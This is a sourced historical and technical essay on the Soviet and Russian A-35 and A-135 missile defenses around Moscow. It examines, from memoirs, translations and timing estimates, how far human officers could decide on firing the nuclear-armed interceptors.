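# Automatic engagement in the Moscow A-35 and A-135 missile defenses

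## The Moscow missile defenses and what an automatic mode could mean

The A-35 and the A-135 are missile defense systems that the Soviet Union, and later Russia, built around Moscow to destroy incoming nuclear warheads in flight. The A-35 went into operation in the 1970s. The A-135 replaced it in 1995 and has remained in service since. Both rely on interceptor missiles designed to carry nuclear charges, so defending the capital would have meant setting off nuclear explosions near it. Russian officers and military writers have described the two systems as fully automated, or fully automatic, and some add that nobody can intervene once the system is operating. Whether a computer could have fired nuclear weapons without a person choosing to do so is harder to establish than those descriptions suggest. The answer depends on which choice is meant, and on two Russian adjectives that translators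 tend to treat as synonyms.

### Hitting a warhead, and why the charge became nuclear

A ballistic missile's engines stop early in its flight, and its warheads then coast through space and fall through the atmosphere toward their targets. To stop a warhead, a defense has to detect it by radar, predict its path and bring an interceptor to the same point at the same moment. It also has to distinguish the warhead from objects released to hide it. In his chapter of Arbatov and Dvorkin's *Missile Defense* (2013), Mikhail Khodarenok, a retired colonel and editor of a Russian military newspaper, called telling them apart the key problem of missile defense since the 1970s. Soviet specialists called the warheads and the objects around them a complex ballistic target. It might include about ten warheads and heavy decoys, a few dozen light decoys and hundreds of thousands of pieces of radar-reflecting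 chaff, with jammers flying among them. The cloud would stretch over 300 kilometers of flight path and be about 100 kilometers across.

The experimental System A had an easier task. Grigory Kisunko's design bureau built it at the Sary Shagan test range, by Lake Balkhash in Kazakhstan. On 4 March 1961, one of its V-1000 interceptors destroyed the warhead of an R-12, an intermediate-range missile fired from the Kapustin Yar range in southern Russia. (DefenceTalk gives 1 March, but 4 March is the usual date.) The interceptor carried a non-nuclear warhead. According to Air Power Australia, a website on military technology, this held 16,000 tungsten carbide balls in a filling of TNT and burst on command into a disc of fragments, which the incoming warhead had to hit.

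A weapon of this kind needs very accurate guidance, which required a lot of equipment. Under the early plans for the A-35, the operational system that grew out of System A, three high-precision radars would have followed each target and as many as eight interceptors would have gone after each warhead, as Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, wrote in another chapter of Arbatov and Dvorkin. Yuri Votintsev, the general who commanded the Soviet missile and space defense troops from 1967 to 1986, wrote in memoirs collected by Поздеев (2019), in *Зона ответственности* ("Zone of Responsibility"), that experiments code-named Operation K had shown that a nuclear charge could replace the fragments and destroy a warhead from considerably farther away. This longer range helped the designers halve the number of firing complexes, from 32 to 16, in their revised design of 1964. Georgy Troshin,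 a retired colonel writing in the same volume, reported that engineers later traded accuracy for explosive power again, replacing the method that used three radar stations with one that used a single station and making up for the poorer guidance with a more powerful charge.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, estimates that the A-35's interceptor carried a nuclear charge of several megatons, and adds that the system's own explosions could blind its radars. In *Preliminary Comments on an Article from the TOP SECRET Version* (1962), CIA analysts who had obtained a secret Soviet military journal thought that the Soviet side preferred to intercept above 130,000 feet, or about 40 kilometers. They guessed that the purpose was to shield the ground in case the incoming warhead exploded at full strength. Even so, Khodarenok concluded in Arbatov and Dvorkin that nuclear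 interception would guarantee numerous nuclear explosions over home territory whatever the size of the attack. Because firing one of these interceptors in earnest meant using a nuclear weapon, it matters a great deal who, if anyone, decided to fire.

### The A-35 and the A-35M

Construction of the A-35 began in 1962. By 1965 the plan called for sixteen launcher complexes, each able to stop one missile, and eight Dunai-3 long-range radars. The American arsenal was already outgrowing this plan. Podvig's chapter in Arbatov and Dvorkin lists 800 Minuteman I missiles and some 380 submarine-launched missiles by the end of that year, and missiles with several warheads each were to follow. State trials showed that the A-35 could hit a missile with a single warhead but could not counter one with more. According to Votintsev's account in Поздеев, the commission accepted the system only for trial operation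 and in practice returned it to industry for improvement, and the builders stopped at eight complexes.

The main command and computing center was at Kubinka, west of Moscow, next to the Dunai-3 radar that NATO called Dog House. A second radar, the Dunai-3U or Cat House, stood at Chekhov, south of the city. Podvig counts four launch sites with two complexes each. Every complex had one radar to follow the target, two to follow the interceptors, and eight A-350Zh missiles, for a total of 64. The Union of Concerned Scientists gives the same total, but Troshin lists only four launchers per complex for the modernized system, which would halve it. The larger figure has more support, though it may include launch positions that the troops did not keep filled.

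The modernized A-35M had a new interceptor, the A-350R, and a different control scheme. Nikolai Rodionov, who commanded the missile defense corps in the late 1970s, recalled in Поздеев that each complex had earlier dealt with its own assigned pair of objects, a warhead and the spent body of the missile that carried it. In the A-35M, the command center ran all the complexes together against a single complex target. Any human control over firing would from then on have been concentrated there.

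Writers date both versions differently, mostly because they use different milestones. For the A-35, Podvig gives 1974, whereas Troshin says the military accepted it in two stages, in 1972 and 1974. For the A-35M, Troshin cites a government decree of 18 December 1977 that accepted it into service, which fits Podvig's date of 1977. Mikhail Tyurin, a former chief engineer at the Kubinka radar site, dated the start of combat duty to 15 May 1978, and DefenceTalk gives the same day. The year 1979 also appears in print. The 1978 date is better supported because Tyurin gave an exact day and was serving as an officer at Kubinka at the time.

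### The treaty and the A-135

By then the two superpowers had agreed to keep such defenses small. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May, let each country defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of silos for intercontinental missiles. Each area could have a radius of 150 kilometers and hold up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors. The radars around the capital had to fit inside six complexes, each at most three kilometers across. A protocol of 3 July 1974 cut the allowance to one area each, and the Soviet Union kept Moscow. The word "automatic" occurs in the treaty only in a ban on machinery for reloading launchers quickly. Neither the treaty nor the protocol has a rule about who or what may order a launch. According to the encyclopedia article *Anti-Ballistic Missile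 Treaty*, the treaty ended when the United States withdrew in June 2002.

Soviet engineers had begun work on the A-135 before the treaty and had planned to place some of its radars 300 and 600 kilometers from Moscow, far outside the permitted circle. In 1973 they revised the design to have 32 long-range interceptors on four of the A-35's launch sites, 64 short-range interceptors on four new sites, and four more to protect the main radar, for a total of exactly 100. The main radar, the Don-2N (Pill Box to NATO), stands at Sofrino, northeast of Moscow. The long-range missile, the 51T6, was meant to intercept warheads above the atmosphere, and the very fast 53T6 was meant to intercept those that had entered it.

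According to Podvig's chapter in Arbatov and Dvorkin, trials at Sary Shagan in 1987 revealed numerous shortcomings, testing continued for two more years, and the system started running in test mode in February 1991 but became fully operational only in 1995. The number of long-range missiles is uncertain. Podvig gave 32 in that chapter but 16 in *Missile defense in Russia* (2017), with 68 short-range missiles in both. The figure of 32 matches the 1973 design. But the chapter also puts the long-range missiles at two positions, and the design allotted eight to each site, so Russia seems to have deployed 16.

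Writers also disagree on when the 51T6 left service. Podvig says about 2006; other published dates are 2003 and February 2007. Some of the missiles may have gone off alert earlier. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, Defense Minister Igor Sergeyev told reporters in February 1998 that Russia was standing a number of them down. By 2017, only the short-range interceptors were left. DFRLab's *#PutinAtWar* (2017) describes a test in November of that year in which a newer model, the PRS-1M, hit a mock target.

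### "Automated" and "automatic"

Russian distinguishes between "automated" (*avtomatizirovannyi*) and "automatic" (*avtomaticheskii*), words that English speakers often use interchangeably. The Soviet state standard *ГОСТ 34.003-90* (L. M. Zaidenberg, Yu. B. Irz, V. D. Kostyukov and colleagues, 1990), a glossary for computerized control and information systems, defines an automated process as one that a person and machines carry out together, and an automatic process as one that runs without a person. It defines an automated system as personnel and the equipment that automates their work. Read strictly, then, a "fully automated" weapon still has a crew with something to do, though an English reader is more likely to assume it has no crew.

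Votintsev called the A-35 "fully automated." Troshin went further and ranked the A-35M's degree of automation with that of the American Saturn-Apollo moon program. Apollo had astronauts on board and many controllers on the ground, so he can hardly have meant that the A-35M worked without people. But the Russian words for "automated" and "automatic" share a root, and the English words are nearly interchangeable in everyday use. A translator who isn't watching for the difference will choose whichever sounds better, and the reader can't tell which word the Russian author wrote.

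The original Russian terms are only limited evidence of what the crew did. The standard took effect in January 1992, long after the A-35 was in service, and it applied to technical documents, not to the memoirs of retired generals. It also allows both words to describe the same system. Zaidenberg and colleagues described the tasks of an automated system as sets of automatic actions, so a crew might switch on a program and then watch it run by itself. A memoir's use of "automated" therefore doesn't prove that an officer approved each shot, nor does "automatic" prove that no one was involved at any stage. Accounts of what the crew had to do, or could not do, are better evidence.

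### Five places for a human decision

A person could have a say at several points between a nuclear interceptor's storage and its detonation. Five of these points matter for the Moscow systems.

1. Mating the warheads. Somebody has to fit the nuclear charge to the missile, which takes hands, vehicles and time. If the charges are kept elsewhere in peacetime, as Votintsev says they were for the A-35M, no computer program can get around this step.

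2. Nuclear release, the permission of the political or military leadership to use nuclear weapons. Leaders can give it during a crisis. They can also give it beforehand to a subordinate commander, a practice known as pre-delegation, and then no call to the leadership is needed when the warheads appear.

3. The switch to combat mode. A missile defense can watch and track for years in a state that does not allow it to launch. An officer may have to change that state by hand, or a signal from the early-warning network might do it.

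4. Approval of each target. Here a person considers one particular object and agrees to fire at it.

5. The power to stop a launch. An officer whose approval the system does not need may still be able to forbid the shot. The difference from approval shows when the officer does nothing: if approval is required the missile stays on its launcher, and if there is only a veto it flies. In the A-35M this power could in principle have lasted beyond liftoff, since Troshin describes ground radars that sent the interceptor its steering commands and the command to detonate. Whether anyone had a switch to hold that last command back is another matter.

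Mating, release and the switch to combat mode are enabling decisions, which people make in advance to allow the system to fire, perhaps hours or days before any warhead is in sight. Approving a target is an engagement decision, which determines what the system fires at. A veto gives an officer less control than either kind of decision, and little if there is no time to use it.

Khodarenok's chapter in Arbatov and Dvorkin shows how a system can be automatic at one of these points and not at another. He wrote that in wartime a missile defense works in fully automatic mode, with all switches and levers blocked so that the crew cannot interfere, and that once somebody has placed it in its combat cycle, even the national leadership cannot intervene. If he is right, nobody approves the targets and nobody can stop a launch. But his wording leaves room for a person to decide to start the combat cycle,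 and he does not discuss who fits the warheads or who authorizes nuclear release. His account is compatible with a defense that cannot fire a nuclear charge until several people have acted but then selects every target automatically.

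## How an interception runs and how much time it leaves for a person

Khodarenok says the switches are blocked. Even if they were not, a person would need time to interfere, and published figures for the radars and missiles partly show how much time there is. The radars have to find a warhead thousands of kilometers away. Its reflecting surface is about a hundredth of an aircraft's, according to Nikolai Ostapenko, one of Kisunko's deputies on the A-35, in an interview with Boris Malashevich, *Исповедь Главного конструктора* ("Confession of a Chief Designer"). He added that these systems were the first in which computers controlled the equipment as well as doing the arithmetic.

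### Early warning

The first sign of an attack should come from satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's engines. Radars along the Russian border pick the missile up later, when it rises above their horizon. If the missile is heading for Moscow, the warning network passes target data to the missile defense, which then "begins its combat cycle," according to Major General Sergei Grabchuk, who commanded Moscow's missile defense division. DefenceTalk reported his interview with the military newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda*.

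An intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour. Because of the Earth's curvature, ground radars give only about 10 minutes' warning, according to *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System* (1994), and perhaps less if a submarine fired the missile. Satellites could therefore add about 20 minutes, but Russia has often had few of them. Podvig wrote in 2017 that the country had no functioning constellation of early-warning satellites. Headlines in the *Blog archive* of his website, Russian strategic nuclear forces, report four working satellites in January 2024 and apparently three in March 2025. By December 2025 the network was "not in good shape."

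People have more room to act at this stage than at any later one. Officers can compare the satellite report with the radar tracks, and leaders can confer. Sputnik's *Always on Guard* (2017), an explainer from the Russian state news agency, describes the leadership weighing a counterstrike in these minutes while combat mode comes on at the A-135, but leaves open whether an officer or a signal turns it on. *Russian/Soviet Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (O'Connor, 2009), written for Air Power Australia, outlines a sequence in which the track data pass through a command center before they reach the Don-2N. So there is a staffed post on the route, though its staff may only monitor the data.

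### Acquisition and trajectory

The Don-2N runs at low power in peacetime and switches to a more active mode for detailed work, according to the most detailed public account of an A-135 engagement, Missilery.info's *Anti-missile ORS-1/53T6 of ABM complex А-135/ RTC-181 "Amur" /5G60*. The site is a hobby reference work in rough machine translation, so its numbers are best taken as reported values. It gives the radar's range against ballistic targets as 1,200 to 1,500 kilometers and adds that other data put it as high as 3,700. Sputnik gives only the larger figure. That figure is a best case, because a warhead 3,700 kilometers away has to be about 1,000 kilometers up to be above the radar's horizon. Intercontinental missiles climb that high, but shorter-range ones generally don't.

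After the engines stop, gravity alone shapes the warhead's path until it meets the atmosphere, so a computer can project the rest of the flight from a series of radar measurements. The projection is rough at first. Missilery.info gives the radar's original angular error as 0.06 degrees, which is about a kilometer sideways at a range of 1,000 kilometers and about 100 meters at 100 kilometers. The computer therefore keeps updating the predicted meeting point as the radar takes new measurements. An operator can watch the tracks and might notice an obvious radar malfunction, but has nothing to add to the calculation.

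### The computers, and sorting warheads from decoys

System A, the experimental predecessor of the A-35, had a vacuum-tube computer called the M-40, which performed up to 40,000 operations a second. According to Khetagurov's *История отечественных управляющих вычислительных машин* (2011) ("History of Domestic Control Computers"), it was the controlling link in a closed loop. It received measurements from distant sites by radio relay and sent commands back the same way. People still had to step in when something broke. Ostapenko recalled that on 4 March 1961, the day of the first successful interception with a live warhead, the crew ran into a ban on radio emissions and then a computer failure. After that, an illuminated board showed the launch, the detonation and the destruction of the target.

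The A-35 used a transistor computer, the 5E92b, and Ostapenko counted 29 of them in the system. Each had two processors that shared a memory, and circuits that checked the arithmetic by comparing remainders after division by three. According to Khetagurov, a standby computer could automatically take over from a faulty one, and priority signals could interrupt a running program. These features automated some of the work that engineers had done by hand in 1961 and made it more practical to let the computers run through an engagement unattended.

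Sorting warheads from decoys was the hardest part. In space, a light decoy and a heavy warhead follow the same path, so the computer has to tell them apart by how they reflect radar waves. In the atmosphere, the air slows the decoys more, and the warheads pull ahead. The 5E92b computer could not follow many objects at once. Ostapenko was chief designer of Argun, an experimental firing complex at Sary Shagan that he and Kisunko wanted to add to the A-35, with control automated from detection to destruction. He planned to use five new 5E53 computers to follow 100 elements of a complex ballistic target. The ministry stopped paying for the 5E53, so Argun used 5E92b machines instead and could follow 13. Ostapenko was bitter about the cancellation, which he calls a crime against the state, but the two numbers give an idea of how much computing power limited the sorting.

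The A-135 had much faster computers. Missilery.info gives 15 million operations a second for the Elbrus-1 and 125 million for the Elbrus-2, about 3,000 times the speed of the M-40. In the early 2000s engineers replaced the Elbrus-2 with a network built around a newer server, the Elbrus-90micro. The site says the Don-2N could at first follow up to 30 ballistic targets at a time and can now follow up to 100. It also describes combat control of the complex as "fully automatic."

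No operator could sort a hundred tracks by eye, and programmers had decided well in advance what the computer would treat as a warhead. V. N. Moiseenko, who ran the bureau that wrote software for Argun and the Don-2N, recalled in *Воспоминания об истории КБ системного программирования* ("Memories of the History of the System Programming Design Bureau") that mass attacks, jamming and the need to defend in every direction made the programs harder to write. The programmers also lacked test stands with the actual computers, so they could not finish the software while others were building the radars. Any mistake in their criteria would still have been in the program during a battle, when nobody would have had time to look for it.

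### Assigning the interceptors

The original A-35 avoided much of the sorting. Its planners expected up to eight American Titan II and Minuteman II missiles, one for each firing complex. Every complex had two channels, so it could send an interceptor at each object in its assigned pair without knowing which was the warhead. According to Ostapenko, each complex also had its own command post. In theory, then, officers at eight places besides the main center might have had a say in a launch.

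In the A-35M, the main center took over the assignment of targets. The system had been designed to intercept eight simple missiles, but Ostapenko says that a party and government decree of June 1975 required the designers to continue the modernization and aim at intercepting one missile with a multi-element payload.

Central control also changed what an officer at a firing complex could sensibly decide. Under the old arrangement, he could have followed his own pair of targets from start to finish. In the A-35M, the choice to send an interceptor at an object depended on what the other complexes were doing, and only the main computers had information from all of them. An officer who held back a launch might have left a gap in the defense without knowing it.

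Missilery.info reports that the A-135 could at first have 36 interceptors in the air at once, 16 long-range 51T6s and 20 short-range 53T6s. Engineers at the test range also studied how missiles launched one second apart affected each other. If the system was meant to fire at about that rate, a person approving every shot would have had about a second for each.

### From launch to detonation

The 53T6 has the best-documented launch sequence. On the command to prepare the missile, ground equipment sets its range measurement to zero, starts sending it steering values, calculates the moment of launch and counts down to it. The missile, about 12 meters long and weighing 10 tons, is out of its silo 0.4 seconds after it starts. According to Missilery.info, it climbs to 30 kilometers in six seconds.

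An ordinary launch button would be nearly useless, because the computer times the launch so that the interceptor and warhead reach the same point together. If a person hesitates, the computer can choose a new meeting point lower down, but a warhead moving at 7 kilometers a second and descending at 23 degrees takes only about nine seconds, or somewhat more as the air slows it, to fall from 30 kilometers to 5 kilometers, the lowest altitude reported for the 53T6. Each second of delay would bring the nuclear explosion almost 3 kilometers closer to the ground. If a person has to consent, it makes sense to ask before the countdown starts. Khodarenok told Sputnik that the A-135 handles even the authorization itself.

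After liftoff there is a short period when the ground has little or no control. The missile flies so fast that electrically charged gas forms around it and blocks radio signals. Early test missiles lost contact for this reason until engineers moved the antennas. The autopilot therefore follows the last steering values it received before launch while the motor burns, for about four seconds. Then the radar picks up the missile's transponder and the computer sends corrections. Someone who wanted to stop the missile would have only the few seconds left after that. In an August 1979 test, a 53T6 destroyed itself about five seconds after leaving its silo, so at least the test missiles had some means of being stopped in flight.

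Only a machine can time the order to detonate accurately enough, even with a nuclear charge. The warhead moves at 7 kilometers a second and the interceptor at up to 5.5, so they can close at 12.5 kilometers a second. A person needs a fifth of a second to react to a light, and in that time the two get 2.5 kilometers closer. A 53T6 fired at a real ballistic target in April 1982 passed about 50 meters from it, a distance the two would cover in four thousandths of a second at that speed.

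### The time budget

The time a person has can be written as a subtraction:

time to decide = warhead's flight time from detection to interception − tracking time − interceptor's flight time

In the most generous case, a warhead is detected 3,700 kilometers away and approaches in a straight line at 7 kilometers a second, the top speed Grabchuk gave. It would arrive in a little under nine minutes. Missilery.info lists a warning time of up to nine minutes, quite possibly from the same calculation. A real warhead follows a curve and moves more slowly near the top of it, so it would take somewhat longer. With the shorter detection range of 1,500 kilometers, the straight-line time is three and a half minutes.

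The interceptor's flight takes up some of that time. If a long-range interceptor meets the warhead 350 kilometers out, the range O'Connor gives for the A-35's A-350, and averages 2.5 kilometers a second, a speed assumed only to show the scale, it needs 140 seconds to get there. If the radar detected the warhead at 3,700 kilometers, more than five and a half minutes remain for tracking and deciding. Even after a minute of tracking, an officer could look at the screen, telephone a superior and get an answer. If the radar detected the warhead at 1,500 kilometers, only 24 seconds remain for both tracking and deciding.

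The late layer leaves much less time. If the defense waits for the atmosphere to strip away the light decoys, starting at an altitude of about 100 kilometers, and intercepts at 30 kilometers, the warhead drops 70 kilometers in between. At a descent angle of 23 degrees, about right for an intercontinental missile on a minimum-energy path, it travels 70 ÷ sin 23°, or about 179 kilometers, which takes 26 seconds. The interceptor may have to fly some distance sideways as well as up, and allowing 10 seconds for its flight leaves about 16 seconds.

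| Case (warhead at 7 km/s) | Warhead's path | Warhead's time | Interceptor's time | Left for tracking and deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected at 3,700 km, met at 350 km | 3,350 km | 479 s | 140 s | 339 s |
| Detected at 1,500 km, met at 350 km | 1,150 km | 164 s | 140 s | 24 s |
| Sorted from 100 km altitude, met at 30 km | 179 km | 26 s | 10 s | 16 s |
| Sorted from 80 km altitude, met at 30 km | 128 km | 18 s | 10 s | 8 s |

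Under these assumptions, a person has less than the full 16 seconds, because the computer needs part of that time to observe which objects are slowing down. If the decoys separate clearly only at 80 kilometers, half of the 16 seconds is gone before a person can act. A steeper descent also shortens the time. At 40 degrees, the whole drop from 100 to 30 kilometers takes 16 seconds, which leaves six for a person.

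A defense could gain time by intercepting warheads at a higher altitude. A. G. Basistov, the A-135's general designer, said after its state trials that the 53T6 could hit targets at three times the altitude for which his team had certified it. If the certified ceiling was the 30 kilometers that Missilery.info lists, this would mean about 90 kilometers. But to meet a warhead at that height, an interceptor has to launch before the air has done much to separate decoys from warheads, so the computer would have to rely on radar measurements made while the objects were still in space, or fire at more objects.

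### The Pershing II problem

Votintsev recalled in his memoirs that Soviet commanders learned in 1979 of an American plan to put 108 Pershing II missiles in West Germany between 1983 and 1985. They believed the missile had a range of 2,500 kilometers and calculated that it would reach Moscow in 10 to 12 minutes. Votintsev compared the missiles to a cocked pistol held to Moscow's temple. The United States gave the range as about 1,800 kilometers, which would have left Moscow out of reach.

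Defense Minister Dmitry Ustinov called a meeting and asked whether the air defense forces could detect a launch within two or three minutes. Votintsev answered that one radar, the west-facing Dunai-3U at Chekhov, could do part of the job. It covered northern and central West Germany, but the south lay too low on its horizon, and by Votintsev's count 27 of the missiles would be based there.

Research institutes offered several slow and expensive remedies. A group of officers at the radar proposed modifying its transmitters to widen the field of view, but specialists from the radio industry ministry objected that the extra load would start a fire. After experiments and stormy meetings, Ustinov approved the officers' plan with additional fire precautions. Votintsev says the modified radar reliably covered all of West Germany.

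If the radar met Ustinov's standard, seven to ten minutes remained before impact. In that time, officers would have had to confirm the warning, reach the leadership, get an answer and switch the defense to combat mode, and the interceptor would still have had to fly to its target. The A-35M also had to be loaded. Votintsev wrote that dummies stood on its launchers in peacetime and that the interceptors received their fuel and warheads at a technical base. Ten minutes would hardly have been enough to fetch and install the real missiles, so against a surprise attack the system depended on someone having ordered them installed earlier, in a crisis.

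The Pershing II also made the calculation harder. Its warhead could steer during the descent, so a path projected from gravity alone would become unreliable just when the short-range interceptors needed it. According to Missilery.info, engineers modified the A-135 between 1984 and 1987 to follow maneuvering targets, and tests in 1987 showed that it could destroy a warhead of this type. The predicted meeting point with such a target may keep moving until the end, so the interception carried out would differ slightly from the one an officer had approved a few seconds earlier.

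### A battle of less than a minute

Grabchuk said in his interview that combat operations take "several dozen minutes" but that the missile defense battle itself "can last less than a minute." DefenceTalk opens with the shorter figure and makes it sound as if Moscow's defenses could deal with an entire attack in that time. The two figures are consistent if the longer one runs from the first detection of a launch and the shorter one covers the shooting. The late-layer calculation gives about the same time as the shorter figure, and the late layer is essentially what the A-135 has left now that the 51T6 is gone.

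A trained officer can press a button within sixteen seconds, so there could have been enough time for a single yes or no to a whole attack. Approving each target separately would leave about 1.6 seconds for each of the ten or so warheads and heavy decoys in a complex ballistic target, even if the computer needed no time. The officer would also be relying on the same computer to identify the warheads, with no independent way to check its judgment. In the late layer, a person could therefore hardly make useful engagement decisions. For the long-range interceptors, a person could make them if the radar detected the warheads early enough, though this doesn't show that anyone was required to.

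Missilery.info describes regular exercises in which the Don-2N's operators and the rest of the system fight simulated attacks in real time. The attacks vary in trajectory, number of warheads and decoys, and difficulty. So operators have duties during a battle, but these could be anything from approving a salvo to watching for faults.

This calculation does not include the decisions that enable the system to fire. A late-layer battle would leave the same 16 seconds whether the leadership had granted nuclear release hours earlier and an officer had then switched on combat mode, or a signal from the warning network had switched it on without anyone's consent.

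## What commanders and designers of the A-35 remembered

Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile and space defense troops for nineteen years, almost certainly knew who was allowed to fire the A-35, but he left that out of his memoirs. He and his colleagues did describe how they tested the system and who looked after its programs, which gives some idea of where it relied on human judgment.

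### Votintsev's "fully automated" system

Votintsev was an artilleryman who had fought at Kursk and later commanded the air defenses of Soviet Central Asia. When the air defense leadership put him forward for the new post in 1967, Dmitry Ustinov, then the Communist Party's secretary for defense matters, was surprised that nobody had found a leading engineer for it. On a first visit to an unfinished firing complex at Klin, Votintsev told Kisunko, the system's general designer, that he had just started first grade. He learned the technology on the job from the people building it, but he had nearly two decades to do so, and he chaired the commission that tested the A-35M. He published his memoirs in a military history journal in 1993, seven years after he retired, and Pozdeev later collected them with colleagues' recollections.

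Votintsev wrote that the state tests of the A-35 confirmed the technical solutions behind "a new, complex, fully automated system" for destroying a missile with one warhead. The test commission, under General A. F. Shcheglov, was checking whether the design could hit its target. "Fully automated" was Votintsev's own description, not an official finding that the system worked without people. The Russian word is *avtomatizirovannyi*, which allows for a crew. He used it again when he praised the chief engineer, A. P. Penkov, for working out how the troops should run and repair such a complicated "automated" weapon.

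Votintsev wrote freely about authority when describing a 1963 incident in Central Asia. Two fighters under his command shot at an aircraft that had crossed the border from Iran, and it crashed 30 kilometers inside Iran while Leonid Brezhnev was addressing the parliament in Tehran. The commander in chief of air defense wanted to court-martial the pilots. Votintsev answered that he would have to stand trial with them, because he had given the order to destroy the aircraft. He also named the three commanders who directed the fighters from the ground.

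His chapter on missile defense has nothing like this. He named dozens of designers, ministers and engineers, and even a warrant officer who helped rebuild a radar transmitter, but nobody with the power to order a launch. Perhaps he named none because no officer had to give such an order. Secrecy would explain the omission just as well, since Moscow still had a missile defense in 1993, while the border incident was thirty years old.

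### The tests of 1970, 1971 and 1977

The designers first tested the A-35's equipment on Aldan, a scaled-down version of the system at the Sary Shagan range. Ostapenko, who helped run the tests there, recalled that an A-350 interceptor first flew from Aldan in April 1962 and that the whole prototype was ready by September 1967. The first attempt to intercept a warhead, early in 1968, failed. Aldan passed its state tests in June 1970.

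In Поздеев, Georgy Troshin described the main event of those tests. On 9 June 1970, with the state commission watching, combat crews intercepted the warhead and the spent body of a ballistic missile, working in "combat duty" mode and under the A-35's general program. Combat duty was the round-the-clock watch that Soviet units kept, so the phrase suggests the crews started from an ordinary watch instead of setting up the equipment by hand for one planned shot. It doesn't mean the system was already in combat mode. Troshin didn't say whether anyone switched the mode that day or approved the target.

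Air Power Australia's *Rus ABM Systems* describes the Aldan trials as including simulated intercepts of R-12 missiles, which is compatible with Troshin's account. The Soviet Union had signed the 1963 treaty against nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space, so an "interception" in 1970 could only mean that the interceptor came close enough for a nuclear charge to have worked. The crews were not firing nuclear weapons, so they did not need authorization to use them. The trials at Sary Shagan therefore could not show whether a real launch would have needed permission from Moscow.

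The next tests took place around Moscow. The commission examined a reduced version of the command and computing center, one Dunai-3 radar and three firing complexes. Votintsev gave no exact dates. Troshin wrote that the first firing complex entered operation in June 1971 and that the tests of others ended in January 1972. Ostapenko said that the builders handed over three complexes in December 1971 and the rest in December 1973. Most of the work therefore probably took place in 1971, the year that Mikhail Tyurin, the engineer from the Kubinka radar site, also gave for the state tests.

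Votintsev added that the units around Moscow used Aldan for their live firing. Troshin counted more than 25 successful launches by crews who travelled to the range. So officers from the Moscow system had real experience of interceptions, but the full system, with all its complexes working together, probably never carried one out.

Nikolai Rodionov, who later commanded the missile defense corps, said the A-35M's state tests ran from 15 August to 21 October 1977. Votintsev, who chaired them, remembered that industry presented the system in May and that the tests took a month. Rodionov's exact dates seem to come from a document, and the process may have begun in May. The commission recommended the system for service. Votintsev wrote that it could now destroy complex ballistic targets "with certain limitations." Troshin, who admired the A-35M, conceded that it still could not cope with many missiles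 that each carried several warheads and decoys.

Rodionov, Votintsev and Troshin don't describe what the crews did minute by minute in 1977. On control, Rodionov says only that the firing complexes now worked under the main center.

### What each author meant by automation

Troshin claimed that the A-35M's combat algorithm provided fully automated centralized combat control "for the first time". If the A-35 was already fully automated in 1971, as Votintsev wrote, the new part must have been the centralization. This reading fits Rodionov's remark and makes Troshin's claim much more modest, but it doesn't establish what the officers at the main center had to do before the first launch.

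Troshin was a doctor of technical sciences and wrote a book about Kisunko. The biographical note in Поздеев lists his awards but no post in the A-35's crews. Much of his contribution is about the ministry officials who forced Kisunko out, and he called Kisunko the "soul" of the project. He had strong reason to present the A-35M as a triumph and little reason to discuss its switches and permissions in detail.

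Ostapenko was just as loyal to Kisunko, but he promised "full automation" of control only for Argun, his own experimental complex, and he listed it among Argun's new features. This is hard to reconcile with Troshin's and Votintsev's accounts, because full automation was hardly new if the A-35 already ran by itself from detection to destruction. Perhaps crews of the original A-35 had to do more between the stages of an engagement than the phrase "fully automated" suggests. Or Ostapenko, still bitter about losing Argun, may have been describing his own project as favorably as he could. He left the program in June 1973, before the A-35M was finished.

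Yevgeny Gavrilin, who had been chief engineer at one of the System A radar sites, listed very complex systems of "automatic control" working in real time among the achievements of missile defense research in *Эпоха «классической» ракетно-космической обороны* ("The Era of 'Classical' Missile and Space Defense," 2008). But the Russian term, *avtomaticheskoe upravlenie*, is also the ordinary name for control engineering, the discipline behind autopilots and thermostats, so an engineer would use it without thinking about launch authority. General V. M. Smirnov, who commanded the same troops from 1992 to 2001, used the word "automatic" in a similar list in his foreword to Pozdeev.

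| Author | Russian term | What he applied it to |
|---|---|---|
| Votintsev | *avtomatizirovannyi* (automated) | The A-35 in its state tests |
| Troshin | *avtomatizirovannyi* (automated) | Central combat control of the A-35M |
| Ostapenko | *avtomatizatsiya* (automation) | Control of the unfinished Argun complex |
| Smirnov | *avtomaticheskii* (automatic) | Control technology that the new troops needed |
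| Gavrilin | *avtomaticheskii* (automatic) | Control technology that came out of the research |

Ostapenko's use of the noun "automation" doesn't help settle whether a person remained involved, because Russian uses the same word either way. Votintsev and Troshin, the two men who described the operational A-35 and A-35M as complete systems, both called them "automated." On this evidence, an English writer who calls them "fully automatic" goes further than either man did.

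### The officers who kept the rules

The troops called the rules that set in advance what the computers would do in a battle "combat algorithms". These rules determined, for example, when a radar track counted as a target and which interceptor should go to it. Alexander Kubarev, a former naval officer, began working on them in 1964 as a major in the directorate that was building the Moscow system. Votintsev credited him with making the case for permanent departments of combat algorithms and programs and with working out their structure. Kubarev ran the department in the missile defense corps by 1967 and the one in Votintsev's headquarters from 1971. Smirnov wrote that every unit of the missile and space defense troops came to have such a department, which he considered a distinctive feature of the service.

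Kubarev said little about the daily work, though he recalled going to Sary Shagan with Votintsev for live firings and going over the results with him afterwards. Votintsev gave more detail. He recalled that in the summer of 1975, he and Kisunko were at the main command and computing center, studying how the combat program had dealt with a complex missile launched in different ways, when the minister telephoned to dismiss Kisunko. The general and the designer had been checking whether the program's choices were right, which nobody could do in the last seconds of an attack.

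Accepting a rule is a real but limited form of human control. The officer agrees to fire at every object that will ever fit the rule, including objects nobody has thought of. This is not an engagement decision, because there is no particular target, and it does not give permission to start a nuclear battle.

Tyurin, who became chief engineer at Kubinka in 1977, added in Поздеев that a unit's chief of staff was responsible for its combat programs. Apparently the commanders regarded the programs as part of how the unit would fight, rather than as a job for the chief engineer. The programs also kept changing. Work on them resumed about a week after the A-35M went on combat duty in May 1978, so by autumn the computer might be running different rules from those a crew had trained with in spring.

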